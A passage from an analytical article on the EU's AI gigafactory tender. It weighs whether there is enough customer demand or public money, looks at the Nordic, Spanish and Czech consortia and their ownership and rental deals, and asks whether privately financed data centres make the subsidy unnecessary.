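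The Commission and the applicants disagree mainly about whether there would be enough customers, which Virkkunen left out of her explanation. Both sides have an interest in their own account. Slow parliaments are a less embarrassing explanation for the Commission than a lack of demand, and companies that complain about demand may get the state to buy more computing hours. The applicants' account is somewhat more credible because Höttges made the same point under his own name and EuroHPC expects hyperscalers to help make the first phase viable.

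The bids should show whether the main obstacle is a shortage of customers or a lack of public money. If customers are scarce, consortia will probably bid close to the minimum size or rely on an American cloud company. Large bids backed by signed European customers would suggest that the main obstacle was a lack of public money.

### Consortia that still formed

Some companies responded to the July call by forming consortia. AIGF Northern brings together the network equipment maker Nokia, the telecoms company Telia, the cloud companies Nscale and Verda, and Skeleton, an Estonian supplier of energy storage for data centres. It plans to connect existing sites across the Nordic and Baltic countries, according to ITPro's *Nokia and Nscale team up on new Nordic AI compute consortium*. Like AION in France, the group includes established companies that still think a bid is worth preparing.

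The founders mainly sell equipment, connections or computing themselves, so their involvement shows less about who would pay to use the machines. Nokia was already interested in 2025, when it led a consortium that wanted to expand the site of the LUMI supercomputer in Finland, as heise online reported. Its interest has lasted through more than a year of delays. Linking existing sites will not be enough to win, because the tender requires one site to reach 75,000 H100-equivalents in the second phase.

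The Spanish consortium has gone further and agreed on how to divide ownership. Infobae reports that the state will hold 47.99% through a public technology company and Catalonia 1%. Santander, Telefónica and the construction group ACS, which is Hochtief's parent, will have 15.67% each, and the software company Multiverse Computing 4%. If the state's €719 million pays only for its shares and the others pay the same price per share, the owners will put in about €1.5 billion in total, including roughly €235 million each from Santander, Telefónica and ACS. The remaining €3.5 billion of the €5 billion project would have to come from lenders or other sources.

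A few hundred million euros from a bank or a telecoms company is much stronger evidence than an expression of interest, but none of the three wants a large share of the risk. In June Telefónica's chief operating officer spoke of holding only 10% to 15%, and the company's final stake is barely higher. The state is by far the largest shareholder and has also authorised €300 million for services through EuroHPC. The Spanish bid shows that private companies will invest when taxpayers carry nearly half of the owners' risk, but not whether they would invest without the state.

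The Czech bid provides the most useful evidence on renting. CRA has signed agreements with Multiverse and the German company Polarise, which together want to take tens of megawatts from the gigafactory, according to Lupa.cz. At the chip prices and power use assumed earlier, the minimum first phase of a medium-sized centre needs only about 10 megawatts, so these two customers could fill it. How much this proves depends on whether the agreements oblige them to pay and on who their own customers are. Polarise itself sells AI computing, so it may have to find the users instead of the gigafactory.

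### Projects that need no EU money

CRA's data centre at Zbraslav, near Prague, will operate even if its EU bid fails, according to e15. Schwarz is building near Berlin, Mistral financed its site near Paris with bank debt, and SoftBank has announced up to €75 billion for data centres in France, nearly four times the original gigafactory plan. Investors evidently expect someone to pay for AI computing in Europe, but they don't need those customers to be European. A centre that rents all its capacity to one American AI company can be a good investment while doing little for the start-ups the EU wants to help.

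These projects weaken the case for subsidising construction. If a centre would open at the same size anyway, public money changes only who uses its chips. CRA, however, could expand its centre into a gigafactory if it won, so the public money should be compared with the extra capacity, not the whole building. If Höttges meant what he said, guaranteed public purchases could help determine whether Telekom's centre is built at all.

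The tender may favour the projects that need help least. Bidders score points for land, permits and a grid connection, and companies that have already started building are the most likely to have them. EuroHPC has a good reason for these criteria, since a site without power could cause years of further delay. But they increase the chance that the EU will pay for computing hours in centres that private investors would have financed anyway.

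A large number of offers in December and February would not prove that the subsidy was necessary, because public purchases at a large centre could reach €2 billion over both phases, enough to attract a company that could build without them. Whether the losing consortia still build centres of the size they proposed will be a better test. If they do, the winners could probably have built theirs without the subsidy too.
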